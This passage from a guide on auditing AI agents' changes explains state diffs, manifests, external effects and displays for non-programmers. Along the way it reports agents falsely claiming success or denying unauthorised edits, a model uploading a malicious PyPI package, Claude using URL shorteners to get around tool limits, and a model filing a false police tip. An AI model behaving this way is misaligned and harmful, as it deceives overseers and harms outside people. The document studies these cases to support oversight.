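| No | No | Yes | False claim of an extra change | 0 |

A disclosed collateral change still needs a decision from the manager, but at least she can make one without the manifest.

False claims are common enough to justify checking. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and modify other agents, compared the modified agents' claims with effect logs, final state and output files. It found a contradiction in 13 of the 33 runs that delivered something. In its other tasks, nine of the builders' final reports lacked support, and all nine claimed completion. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion. In this small sample, such admissions were much more reliable than claims of success.

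An agent can also falsely claim that it left something alone. In 12 of Khurdi's 16 runs of the main task with Llama 3.3 70B, the agent made an unauthorised change and said it had refused. Someone reading only the conversation would have counted those runs as safe. This happened only once in the confirmatory test, although Khurdi had expected it to be a general problem. Kaya and colleagues measured database damage from state diffs and found that at least 4% of the reports agents wrote after doing damage missed or denied the change. The true share is probably higher, because their scoring also accepted some misleading reports.

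How to check a claim depends on its type. Of the 20,641 claims that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich extracted from coding agents' reports, 62.7% described actions, 32.0% described outcomes and 5.3% described things the agent had not done. Claims about actions that change something are the easiest to check, because they should have matching entries in the manifest. A claim such as "I did not change any bank details" is false if the manifest lists even one altered account. If it lists none, the claim holds only for the systems the manifest covers.

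Outcome claims such as "the bug is fixed" are harder to check because no single change corresponds to them. Yang and colleagues analysed false claims in coding agents' reports and found 56 that drew a broader conclusion from a partial result. One agent reported that a program "should start normally" after a test that had not used the program's actual services. The manifest should mark such a claim as unconfirmed, not false, unless someone has checked the outcome separately.

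A claim may also come from another agent. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) notes that Anthropic has acknowledged Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from subagents without verifying them. The comparison should therefore use the system's state as evidence, even when the main agent has accurately repeated what a subagent told it.

### Coverage by count and by severity

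The supplier summary covers 87% of the changes but none of the eight that need attention. If the agent had made 540 requested changes and the same eight collateral ones, a similar summary would cover 98.5% and still omit all eight.

Weighting each change by its severity gives a more useful figure:

coverage = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of change i, and cᵢ is 1 if a reader could learn of the change from the summary and 0 otherwise. Suppose each requested change has weight 1, and collateral changes of low, medium and high severity have weights 1, 3 and 10. The eight collateral changes then have a total weight of 57, and coverage falls to 54/111, or 49%. With severity weights of 1, 10 and 100, it falls to 54/575, or 9%.

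Both sets of weights are defensible, so a single percentage depends mostly on who chose the weights. A firm can use weighted coverage to compare two agents if it sets the weights beforehand. For an individual task, separate counts are clearer. The summary covered 54 of 54 requested changes, 0 of 5 high-severity collateral changes, 0 of 2 medium-severity ones and 0 of 1 low-severity one.

### Requests with no complete list

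If the manager had asked the agent to "tidy up the supplier records", nobody could have listed all the acceptable changes in advance. Even a request that seems precise can authorise too much. In one task from Kaya and colleagues, a user names the five tables that an application needs and tells the agent to remove anything else. The database also holds a backup copy of the orders, which is not among the five. Read literally, the request allows the agent to delete the backup, although few users would want that. Many agents deleted it in this task and in another about freeing disk space, and it was the only thing lost in 215 of the 392 runs that ended in permanent loss.

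For such tasks, the manager can divide changes into allowed, forbidden and needing review. She might allow corrections to spelling and phone numbers, forbid changes to bank details, and require review for deletions. The closed-world rule can still cover everything outside the supplier table, because tidying records doesn't require a purchase, a mail rule or a new permission, however loosely she words the request.

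Kaya and colleagues also protected every fiftieth row by marking it as under legal hold. They identified these rows by a hash of their original fields, so that adding a legitimate column would not look like damage. A firm could do the same for records that must not change, such as those involved in a dispute.

If a request has two plausible meanings, the safest list allows no changes until the agent has asked which one the user intends. *Task Success Is Not Enough* uses this rule. In 38.8% of the runs with ambiguous requests, the models made a change without asking first, even though they had been told to ask.

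### Acceptable differences and false alarms

A strict list can reject good work. When two supplier records are duplicates, the agent could reasonably keep either one, but a list with fixed record numbers would flag one of those choices. The condition that a record with the same tax number remains would accept both. Conditions work less well for text, because an email can explain the new payment terms in many ways.

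*MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that simulates 35 services, including email, calendars and payment systems. A language model compares the agent's database changes with those from a reference solution and can accept valid alternatives. It also looks for inappropriate changes to unrelated data. The benchmark takes the majority verdict of three separate judgements.

Human reviewers agreed with the verdicts on database changes in 97.5% of audited cases. This is encouraging, but the reviewers could read one of the model's explanations, which may have influenced them. The agreement rate also doesn't separate missed collateral changes from false alarms, and a missed change is usually worse for the manager.

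Fixed rules make mistakes too. The benchmark also checks the final state with ordinary code, and the benchmark's paper estimates that this code wrongly rejected 2.1% of attempts before it was corrected. The errors turned up in a review of cases where the code and the model disagreed.

A firm could combine the two methods in the same way. Exact rules are better for recipients, amounts, permissions and bank details, where a small difference matters. A model can judge whether an email's wording fits the request. The model's approval should move an entry lower in the manifest rather than remove it, so the manager can still find a change the model misjudged.

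Comparing states also can't show that an agent reached the right result by a forbidden method. Zhu and colleagues therefore score the final state, compliance with the rules about how to do the work, and the evidence in the report separately. If the manager required approval before each deletion, she would need the action log and approval records to check that the agent had obtained it.

### State outside the snapshot

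Pysklo and colleagues leave notifications, analytics and caching out of their simulated services because the agent can't see these effects and they don't bear on its score. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but a manifest can't leave them out, because a notification the agent triggers can matter more to the manager than the record the agent edited.

Other hidden state is inside the software. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) replayed the recorded code of 71 failed AppWorld runs and checked whether the printed output, database changes and test results were the same as before. Only 42 matched. When they reset the random number generator before every step, 68 matched. In 25 of the 29 runs that did not match at first, the earliest difference was in text that varied with the expiry times of login tokens. In the other four, the output and test results matched, but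 the database had different rows, including different password-reset codes.

An expected-change list should therefore not require a specific value for a random code. It can accept any value in that field, provided the task gave the agent a reason to request a reset.

Two environments with identical databases can behave differently. AppWorld keeps its list of cancelled login tokens in memory, outside the database. Liu and Lu took two replays of one run with matching database rows and ran the same short program in each. The program logged out and then tried to use an earlier token. The token still worked in one replay, where the program created a playlist, but the service refused it in the other. A state diff taken before the program ran would have shown no difference. This kind of state can only be checked reliably by testing it directly, for example by trying to log in with a token that should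 no longer work.

The comparison can also overwrite the final state the agent left. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a benchmark that finds the correct final state by running a reference solution in the agent's database, and then never restores the agent's version. The study's software scored each run afterward, so it was comparing the reference solution with itself. To avoid this, the software that builds a manifest should save S₁ as soon as the agent stops and do all its checks on a copy.

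## Tracing effects on other people and systems

By 18:00 on the day of the supplier task, the slowest audit log has arrived and the manifest is final. It correctly lists all 62 changes, including the wrong account number in supplier record 0287. At 23:00, the firm's nightly payment run reads that number and pays $2,300 to the wrong account. Overnight, six suppliers reply to the agent's emails about payment terms, and the forwarding rule copies their replies to a mailbox outside the firm.

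The manifest omits the payment and the six copies, although every entry in it is accurate. They happened hours after the agent stopped, so the snapshots taken before and after its run couldn't include them. They are external effects, meaning consequences for people or systems outside the environment that the agent's operator controls. They matter more to the purchasing manager than most of the 62 changes.

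### How effects spread

A message can do harm when someone acts on it. A supplier that mistakenly receives another supplier's payment terms might expect to be paid late and hold back a delivery. The manifest records the email's address and text, but not the decision to hold back the delivery, which is made at another company.

Software sometimes acts on the message before anyone reads it. A supplier's system might copy new payment terms from an email into its billing records. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, background workflows also changed records without notifying the agent. An administrator could look up those changes, but the manager can't search another company's logs.

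Nobody can list in advance everyone a public post or upload will affect. In a cybersecurity test that Anthropic reviewed, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public source of most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. A list of the agent's uploads would not include those installations. Such effects can be common in a badly contained test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model's unsanctioned actions affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

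Copied data is hard to trace because deleting the original leaves the copies in place. Anyone who opened the shared folder could have downloaded the supplier list. Even a step that looks like reading can leave data with another company. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude using URL-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. To create a short link, an agent has to give the service the full address, including any private information in it.

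The effects of a standing rule add up. At six messages a day, the forwarding rule would send 42 in a week.

The payment run is the hardest route to spot because everything in it works normally. The payment software reads a supplier's account number and pays the invoice, as it does every night. Its log lists the payment under the software's own user account and doesn't mention the agent. To find the connection, someone has to check which other processes read the fields the agent changed.

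### The false tip to Philadelphia police

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website. The model was running a test in which it made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out.

ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of the model's instructions, which banned logins, new accounts, personal details, purchases and destructive submissions but didn't forbid sending ordinary forms. The model filled in the tip form on a page about a homicide, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page and asking the police to get in touch. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that the website gave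 no description of the perpetrator and that the model left the name and contact fields empty.

Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days later. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that it was in the company's own test logs. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to the Associated Press account in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in the website's tip records, marked as spam and never forwarded. Both organisations had held a record of the tip for more than two months without noticing it.

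The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Detection took 72 of the 81 days, and the nine days it then took to notify the police are harder to defend. Anthropic's report dates the notice to 8 October and says the company told the police "as soon as our technical review was complete". Anthropic may have needed that review to understand the model's behaviour, but the police could have discarded the tip once they knew its time, its text and that a model had written it.

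Anthropic judges that the cases in its report had "minimal real-world impact". The tip probably did have little impact, but that was partly luck. It went to spam, for reasons police officials have not explained, and a detective might otherwise have spent time on it. The tip also stayed in the records, where someone reopening the case could have found it years later, so the notice was still worth sending after 81 days.

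### A same-day list of submissions

If Anthropic had compiled a list each night of everything its test agents had submitted to outside websites, the entry for 18 July could have given the time, the police website, the text of the tip and the empty contact fields. The reader would not have had to check whether the tip was true, because a language model can't have seen anyone on a street. Anthropic could have called the police the next day.

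Someone would still have had to notice the entry. Tests on random web pages could produce thousands of submissions, and many websites handle searches the same way as forms. Sorting the list by recipient would help. Any submission to the police, a court or a hospital should go at the top, even if its text looks harmless.

The list could not have shown what the police did with the tip. The website might have confirmed receipt, but the spam flag was in the police's own system. The list also could not have prevented the submission, because the form had already been sent. The software around the agent would have had to block the form or hold it for approval. Telling the agent not to submit may not be enough, since the Associated Press also mentions a case in which a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission.

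Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic has since built tools that blocked all the cases in the company's report when it tested the tools on them. This is only weak evidence that the tools would block new cases, because the company already knew about the ones it tested. Anthropic has also turned off live internet access for internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring is reliable.

Searching old logs is a poor substitute for a list made at the time. In its earlier search for cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic checked about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it overlooked another set of runs with internet access. In August, it found a fourth incident in those runs, dating from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, but found nothing else as severe. The models in those tests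 were supposed to have no internet access, so even a basic list of the outside addresses they contacted would have revealed the problem on the first day.

### When the manager can learn of each effect

The manager can learn some facts about the supplier task from the manifest at 18:00 and others only by checking later, and she may never learn the rest.

| Change | In the manifest at 18:00 | Needs a later check | May stay unknown |
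|---|---|---|---|
| Bank details in record 0287 | Old and new account numbers | The $2,300 payment at 23:00 | What the recipient did with the money |
| Forwarding rule | Destination and which emails it copies | The six forwarded replies | Who read or copied them |
| Email to the wrong firm | Address and text | Whether it bounced or the firm replied | Whether anyone acted on it |
| Supplier list in a shared folder | Contents and who can open the folder | Downloads, if the service logs them | Copies made after a download |
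| Add-on's access to contacts | Level of access | Which contacts it read, if the service logs this | What the add-on's maker did with them |

The 18:00 manifest can warn of the $2,300 payment, though it hasn't happened yet. The builder can look up the time of the next payment run and any invoices due for the three altered records. The entry for record 0287 could then read "Next use: payment run at 23:00, $2,300 due". If the manager restored the account number before the run, there would be no wrong payment to trace.

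Correcting the record after the payment protects later payments but doesn't recover the $2,300. The database rule had copied the account number from a sister company's record, so the money probably went to a firm the manager already deals with. That firm may be willing to return it, but its staff could also have applied it to one of their own invoices. The other two altered records caused no payment that night only because neither supplier had an invoice due.

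The manifest should record the result of a check separately from any conclusion about the outcome. If the agent found "No reply from the firm by 10 March" but recorded only "The firm took no action", the manager might mistake that guess for a fact and drop the matter.

### Following up on outbound contacts

A firm can trace most of these effects with a short procedure:

1. **List every outbound contact.** This includes messages, form submissions, uploads, purchases, shared files and new permissions. It should also include changes to internal records that another process will use to contact or pay someone.
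2. **Name the recipient and the likely follow-on.** For an email, the entry should identify the firm and what it might do after reading the message.
3. **Set a time to recheck.** Where possible, the first check should come before the next use of the changed data. A later check should allow enough time for the effect to appear in a log.
4. **Decide whom to notify.** One named person should make this decision, since otherwise each team may assume that another has done it.

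For the supplier task, which ran on 3 March, the result could look like this:

| Recipient or process | Likely follow-on | When to check | Whom to notify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment run | Pays suppliers at the wrong account | Before 23:00, then after each run until the records are correct | Finance staff; after a payment, the bank and both suppliers |
| Outside mailbox | Someone reads suppliers' replies | At once, and again after removing the rule | Security staff; the six suppliers if the replies were confidential |
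| Firm that got the wrong email | Acts on another supplier's terms | 4 March for a bounce, 10 March for a reply | That firm and the supplier whose terms it received |
| People who can open the shared folder | Download the supplier list | Same day, then a week later | Privacy staff if outsiders have access |
| Add-on's maker | Copies the manager's contacts | Same day, and before the refund deadline of 17 March | The maker, to ask for deletion |
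| 18 intended suppliers | Reply, or never receive the email | 4 March | Only those whose email bounced |

The first two rows need attention that evening. The 18 emails the manager asked for need much less attention, but if one bounced, the supplier would not know about the new terms.

The firm can't rely on a finished agent to do these checks. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Always-On Agents* that developers usually build agents to discard what they learned when a task ends. The recheck times therefore belong in a calendar or ticket system, with a person responsible for each. If the firm schedules an automatic check instead, that job is a new standing rule and needs its own entry and end date.

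Ding and colleagues' survey is mainly about agents that keep information between sessions, such as memories, permissions and lists of open tasks. It includes external commitments in what these agents must account for, because people must be able to trace each commitment to the stored information that authorised it. Examples include a partially completed purchase and a deletion request that has reached only some of the places where the data is held.

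Someone in the finance department who finds the odd $2,300 payment in April could use the same kind of link to trace it back to record 0287, then to the agent's save of record 0113, and finally to the manager's request to merge duplicates. For the six forwarded replies, the trail would end at a rule that no instruction authorised. The follow-up list runs the other way, from a change to its possible consequences, so the links and the list should use the same record numbers and message identifiers.

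An agent's saved notes can also cause further external effects. If the supplier agent saved the wrong firm's address as a supplier contact, it could email that firm again next month, even after the manager has apologised. Someone should therefore correct the notes as well as the supplier database.

Ding and colleagues classified 435 works and found more research on how agents accumulate and retrieve stored information than on how to govern or recover it. They say their collection doesn't cover the whole field, but the finding suggests that a firm will have to build much of this follow-up itself.

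### Notifying third parties

The manager should generally notify outside parties who might act on false information or whose data the agent exposed. Notifying them matters more when they can't discover the problem themselves. Supplier 0287 will eventually notice a missing payment, but the six suppliers can't see that a rule forwarded their replies.

Waiting for a full investigation makes the notice more accurate, but leaves the recipient working with bad information. Instead, the sender can first identify the message or payment, say that it was a mistake and ask the recipient not to act on it, then send a second notice explaining the cause once somebody has found it. For the Philadelphia tip, a first notice on 28 September would have taken a few sentences.

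Privacy laws and contracts can also set deadlines for reporting a leak, and the time allowed may start when the firm discovers it. So the manager should tell whoever handles data protection as soon as she finds the forwarding rule, without waiting to learn who read the messages.

A notice is also an outbound message and can make things worse. If the manager forwarded the original email to explain the mistake, she might reveal the terms to more people. A person should check the recipient and text before the notice goes out, particularly if the same agent drafts it. The notice and any compensating action then each get their own entry in the manifest.

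### How far tracing should reach

Tracing needs a stopping point because every effect can have further effects. A supplier that doesn't receive its $2,300 might pay one of its own suppliers late. The manager can't follow that chain, and she has no right to inspect another company's accounts.

A reasonable default is to trace each effect to the first outside party and give that party enough information to continue tracing it in its own systems. The firm should trace further when the possible harm is serious and only its records show the connection. For example, if the wrong firm replied that it had passed the supplier's terms to a competitor, the manager would have good reason to contact the competitor too.

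Recipients' own checks are worth having, though they are not enough. Police tip lines already receive false tips from people, and a careful finance department confirms new bank details before paying, which would have stopped the $2,300 payment. But the police could not have learned from an anonymous form that a company's test had produced it. An agent can also submit forms far faster than a person, so leaving all the checking to recipients would let operators shift much of the burden of their mistakes onto others.

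On the sending side, responsibility for tracing effects should depend on who can get the evidence. The manager knows the suppliers and can judge what they are likely to do. Her firm's administrators can search the mail and payment logs. The agent's vendor may be the only one able to see that the same fault has affected other customers, and if so it should warn them, which it can do without reading their email.

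Some checks will always be inconclusive. If the owner of the outside mailbox doesn't respond, the firm may have to stop trying to find out who read the six replies. The entry should then read "six messages forwarded, readers unknown", with the date of the last attempt, so that anyone who later finds a leaked reply can start investigating from there.

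## Showing the changes to people who are not programmers

At 18:00, the purchasing manager has five hours to correct the account number in record 0287 before the payment run. The manifest lists the change among 61 others, so she has to find it and recognise it as a mistake. Programmers usually review changes as lines of text added and removed, which suits code, but documents, spreadsheets, inboxes and business records each need a different display.

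### Documents

A reader needs to see which words the agent added or removed, what text it moved, and whether it altered formatting or deleted comments. Microsoft Word's Track Changes covers most of this. According to Microsoft's *Advanced Track Changes Options*, Word by default underlines insertions and strikes through deletions. It marks moved text with a double strikethrough in the old location and a double underline in the new one. Users can turn off the tracking of moves and formatting.

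When someone cuts and pastes text, Word tracks it as a move. If an agent instead deletes a paragraph and writes it again elsewhere, Word may show a separate deletion and insertion. The reader then has to compare the two to find out whether any words changed.

Microsoft's Copilot edits Word documents directly. According to Microsoft's *Edit with Copilot in Word*, its edits appear as tracked changes only if Track Changes is on. Copilot may also delete a comment, such as "Legal has not approved this clause", when it changes the paragraph the comment is attached to.

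According to the same guide, Copilot can't turn on Track Changes. But Hendrich's *Copilot in Word* (2026) announced in April that users could turn it on from Copilot, and Microsoft's *MC1384426* (2026) scheduled the worldwide release for June and early July, so the guide is probably out of date. Users should still check the setting before they ask for an edit, because turning it on later doesn't mark earlier changes.

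Claude for Word, an add-in from Anthropic, can record every edit as a tracked change. When Claude works through reviewers' comments, it also replies to each one to explain what it did. These replies are Claude's own account, but readers can check them against the tracked changes. Anthropic's audit logs for large organisations don't include the add-in's activity, so anyone building a manifest would need another source, such as the company's Compliance API.

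In Google Docs, the Gemini assistant presents its edits as suggestions. Google's *Write & edit with Gemini in Docs* describes buttons to accept one suggestion, accept all or reject all, and 9to5Google (2026) reports that the edits stay private until the user approves them. Google (2026) has since added suggestions based on reviewers' comments. For suggested edits in general, Google also lets users preview the document with or without the changes. Suggestions are safer than direct edits, but users can accept all of them with one click, however many there are.

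### Errors that build up over many edits

These displays matter most when an agent edits the same document repeatedly. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on real documents from 52 professional fields. Each model was asked to make an edit and then reverse it. In one case, the model had to split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back in date order, which would reproduce the original ledger if done perfectly.

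They repeated this with different edits and scored the result by

RS@k = sim(s, ŝ)

Here s is the original document, ŝ is the document after k edits, and sim is a measure of similarity from 0 to 1 designed for that type of document. The table gives scores out of 100 for the three best models. A severe error is a loss of at least 10 points in one pair of edits.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with a severe error within 20 edits |
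|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55.2% |

The average loss after 20 edits was about 25% for these three models and about 50% across all 19. The scores give more weight to important content, so a 25% loss doesn't mean that a quarter of the words were wrong. In a recipe, for example, changing 200 g of butter to 800 g would lower the score far more than rewording a sentence.

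Severe errors caused about 80% of the total loss, while many edits did almost no harm, so checking only a few edits could easily miss the damage. The best models also corrupted content more than they deleted it. Corruption is harder to notice because nothing seems to be missing.

The test is harsher than most office work, since nobody corrected mistakes between edits. In the main test, the models also had to write out the changed files in full, but giving four GPT models tools for editing files and running code lowered their final scores by another 6 points on average. Laban and colleagues used a basic harness, so a better one might help. Newer models probably do better too, since the final score rose from 14.7 for GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT-5.4, released 16 months later.

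Python code was the only field in which most of the models preserved documents almost perfectly, so a programmer's good experience with an agent is weak evidence that it can safely edit a contract or a ledger.

A document view should let readers compare the current text with the copy from before the first edit, as well as with the previous version. If a manager misses an error in the fourth edit and accepts it, a comparison with the previous version won't mark that error when she reviews the fifth.

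### Spreadsheets

In a spreadsheet, a reader has to distinguish a changed formula or input from a changed result. Suppose a sheet lists 40 invoices totalling $50,000, and one cell contains a 2% discount for early payment. If the agent changes the discount to 3%, that one edit lowers the amount due on all 40 invoices and reduces the total from $49,000 to $48,500. The display should show the edit first, then the results that depend on it.

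The opposite can also happen. An agent might replace a formula with the number it currently produces. Nothing looks different, but the cell won't update when the next invoice arrives.

Deleting a row moves every row below it up, so a comparison by cell position could list hundreds of changes that nobody made. Matching rows by supplier number avoids this.

Excel's Show Changes pane lists who changed a cell, what they changed, when they changed it and the previous value. Microsoft's *Show changes made in a workbook* says users can narrow the list to a range of cells and go back 365 days. The pane covers values, formulas and operations such as sorting and deleting cells. According to Microsoft's *Get help with Show Changes in Excel*, it omits formatting, charts, filters, hidden cells and changes to PivotTables, which are Excel's summary tables. If an agent hid three overdue invoices, the pane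 would not list that change.

An empty pane doesn't prove that nothing changed either. Editing the file in an older version of Excel clears the pane, and a user can clear it for everyone with a command in Excel for the web. Version History still lets people view earlier copies of the workbook.

The pane may also lack previous values for edits made through code or an add-in. This could affect Claude for Excel, which is an add-in. An older Anthropic help page said Claude highlighted every cell it updated and added a comment. The current guide, *Use Claude for Excel*, doesn't mention highlights or comments, but it says Claude warns users before overwriting data.

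Microsoft has made Copilot's edits easier to identify. *What is New in Excel for May 2026* (2026) announced an icon that marks them in the Show Changes pane in Excel for the web. Releasebot's *Excel Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces Microsoft's announcements, reports that in November the pane began grouping Copilot's edits into summary cards for people testing early versions on Windows.

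Users can also ask Copilot what it has changed. Microsoft's *Review the change history of your workbook with Copilot in Excel* explains that the answer covers only changes in the workbook's history. The answer is therefore more reliable than an account based on the agent's conversation, but it has the same gaps as the pane.

Google Sheets hides unchanged rows in its version history by default, which makes edits easier to find, and one checkbox restores the full sheet (Google, *Understand changes more quickly with condensed version history in Sheets*, 2025). Users can also right-click a cell to see its previous value. But Google (2019) warned that this cell history may omit formatting changes, added or deleted rows, and changes made by formulas. In the discount example, the discount cell's history would show the edit, but the histories of the 40 amounts due might not show that those amounts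 changed.

### Inboxes

An agent can change an inbox in ways that are hard to see from the inbox. If the agent archives a supplier's message, the inbox looks the same as if the message had never arrived. If the agent opens an unread message and marks it as read, the inbox's owner may never look at it.

Ordinary mail programs keep sent messages, deleted messages and rules in different places. The manager would have to check all of them, and in the sent folder she would find 19 similar emails, 18 of which are correct. A manifest can bring these changes together:

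- For a sent email, it should show the actual recipients, the attachments and the full text.
- For a deleted email, it should show the sender, the subject and how long the message can still be restored.
- For an archived or labelled email, it should show where the message is now and whether it was unread.
- For a new rule, it should show which messages the rule applies to, what it does with them and where it sends them.

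A rule is easier to understand with examples. The entry for the forwarding rule could list the messages from last week that it would have copied. The manager might skim over a technical condition, but she would recognise a confidential email from a supplier.

### Business records

For a business record, the old and new values should appear side by side under the field name the reader normally sees. "Bank account: ending 4471, now ending 9020" is much clearer than an internal column name and a version number. If the source didn't capture the old value, the screen should show "not recorded".

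Links to other records are just as important. Record 0287 is worrying because an invoice for $2,300 is due that night. When the agent merges record 0341 into record 0120, the manager needs to know whether any open invoices moved too. The two supplier records alone could look correct even if an invoice was no longer linked to a supplier.

### What people miss when they check an agent's work

A clearer display doesn't necessarily help people find more mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants from a large technology firm, and eight people took part in both of the first two.

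In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once and could view the agent's steps and screenshots. One participant believed a log entry that listed three items as added to a restaurant order, although the cart contained only two. In another task, participants used the agent to compare the prices of aquarium passes and daily tickets, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In the most common error, the agent guessed a child's ticket price that it couldn't find. It did this six times, and only three participants noticed.

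The second study compared three ways to summarise a finished task. Participants identified 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between formats, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

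The third study added the checklist to the full record of steps, with highlights and links between them. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the original interface and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts below follow from the study's published percentages and averages.

| Result | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
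| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Average time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |

The new interface saved time, but people accepted just as many wrong answers and were more confident when they did. Twelve participants are too few to rule out a moderate gain or loss in accuracy. Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the interfaces.

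Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that green check marks may have contributed to the false confidence. They prepared the checklists by hand and marked a requirement as met whenever the agent's record indicated that it was, even if the record was wrong. A manifest could have the same flaw, so it should show a check mark only beside a change whose receipt reads "Effect confirmed".

People may also be paying little attention by the time the manifest arrives. In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four software engineers use a coding agent to write a script that copied spreadsheet data. The engineers put the most effort into the plan. Two looked away while the agent worked, and another dismissed its output with the remark that became the paper's title. Afterwards, none could correctly say how many functions the script contained.

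This is weak evidence, since there were only four people and no comparison group. A person could also reasonably ignore the number of functions if the resulting spreadsheet was correct.

Neither study tested a list of changes or people like the purchasing manager. She knows her suppliers, so she might spot an email to the wrong firm faster than the participants spotted a wrong ticket price. She may find a formula or a mail rule harder to read than an engineer would. Programmers can test code by running it, but a wrong account number looks as plausible as the right one, so she might have to phone the supplier to check.

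### The supplier manifest on one screen

The screen below shows all 62 changes in 11 lines. Its heading could read "8 unexpected changes, 54 expected; all sources up to date at 18:00 on 3 March". The unexpected changes come first, in order of severity.

| Change | Effect outside the firm | Undo control and its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Record 0287: bank account ending 4471 changed to 9020 | $2,300 payment due at 23:00 | Restore 4471; won't recover payments already sent |
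| Record 0288: bank account ending 1836 changed to 9020 | No payment due tonight | Restore 1836; won't recover payments already sent |
| Record 0290: bank account ending 6052 changed to 9020 | No payment due tonight | Restore 6052; won't recover payments already sent |
| Mail rule created | Yes: copies suppliers' replies to an outside mailbox | Delete rule; won't retrieve copies |
| Supplier list exported to a shared folder | Possible: people with access can download it | Delete file; won't remove downloaded copies |
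| Email about another supplier's terms sent to the wrong firm | Yes | Draft a correction; can't unsend the email |
| Add-on given access to contacts | Yes: its maker may have copied them | Withdraw access; won't delete copies |
| Add-on bought for $49 | Yes | Request a refund by 17 March; won't withdraw access to contacts |
| 18 duplicate records deleted (open list) | None found | Restore all or selected records |
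| 18 supplier records updated, contact details only (open list) | None found | Restore all or selected values |
| 18 emails about payment terms sent (open list) | Yes: 18 suppliers | Draft a follow-up; can't unsend the emails |

Each button's label should name the action it performs. The manager can tell what "Restore 4471" will do, but "Undo" beside a sent email would mislead her, because the software can't unsend it. A single "Undo all" button would be worse, because it would reverse the merges she wanted and still leave 19 emails in other people's inboxes.

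Opening a line should show the full receipt. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study also wanted an overview they could expand to see the details.

### Grouped changes or a full list

Grouping the 54 expected changes hides details, so one bad entry is easier to overlook than in a full list. If one of the 18 updates had erased a supplier's postcode, the line "contact details only" would still be accurate.

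Each group of changes should show which fields changed and how often, such as "18 phone numbers, 4 addresses", and list anything unusual separately. An erased value should have its own line even when the request allowed the agent to edit that field.

Microsoft describes the grouped cards in Excel as a way to avoid checking edits one at a time and to "feel confident in the result". Confidence is a poor measure of success, because the participants in the third study became more confident without catching more errors. A better test would be to plant mistakes in some of the groups of edits and count how many people find them.

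### Plain-language labels or exact values

A model can turn a technical entry into a sentence that a manager understands immediately, but the sentence can be wrong or make a serious change sound routine. "Supplier payment information refreshed" is easy to read, but it gives her no reason to open the entry.

Models are also unreliable judges of how much a change matters. Laban and colleagues compared their purpose-built similarity measures with general ones, including ratings by GPT-5.4. The general measures explained at most 25% of the variation in the purpose-built scores.

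For common changes, ordinary software can fill in a sentence template from the receipt, such as "Bank account ending [old] changed to [new]". A model can explain unusual entries, such as a complicated mail rule, if the exact values stay visible beside its explanation. The manager shouldn't have to open another screen to find the account number or the recipient's address.

### Approval before or review afterwards

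Approval before a change can prevent harm, and the engineers in Catalan and colleagues' study paid the most attention at the planning stage. Excel now has a plan mode, announced in Microsoft's *What's New in Excel (April 2026)* (2026). According to the accountancy body ICAEW, it shows Copilot's planned edits to a workbook and lets the user ask for changes to the plan before Copilot makes them.

However, a plan covers only what the agent expects to do. In the first Magentic-UI study, the agent guessed a ticket price after failing to find the real one, so the participant could not have rejected the guess at the planning stage. Approval also takes the user's time. Participants liked it when the agent asked questions, but some wanted to answer them all at once. When it asked them to approve an action, some wanted to propose an alternative rather than accept or reject it.

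Review after the task is based on what actually happened and suits changes that are easy to reverse, but it comes too late for a sent email or a payment. Suggestions in a document combine the advantages of reviewing before and after, because the reader sees the exact edit before it takes effect. Email drafts can do the same.

The manager could use both kinds of check. If the software had required her approval for the emails, the purchase, the export, the mail rule and the new permission, she could have stopped five of the eight unexpected changes. She would still have needed the manifest to see the three altered bank accounts, because a database rule made those changes and no approval request would have shown them.

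## Undoing mistakes with the manifest

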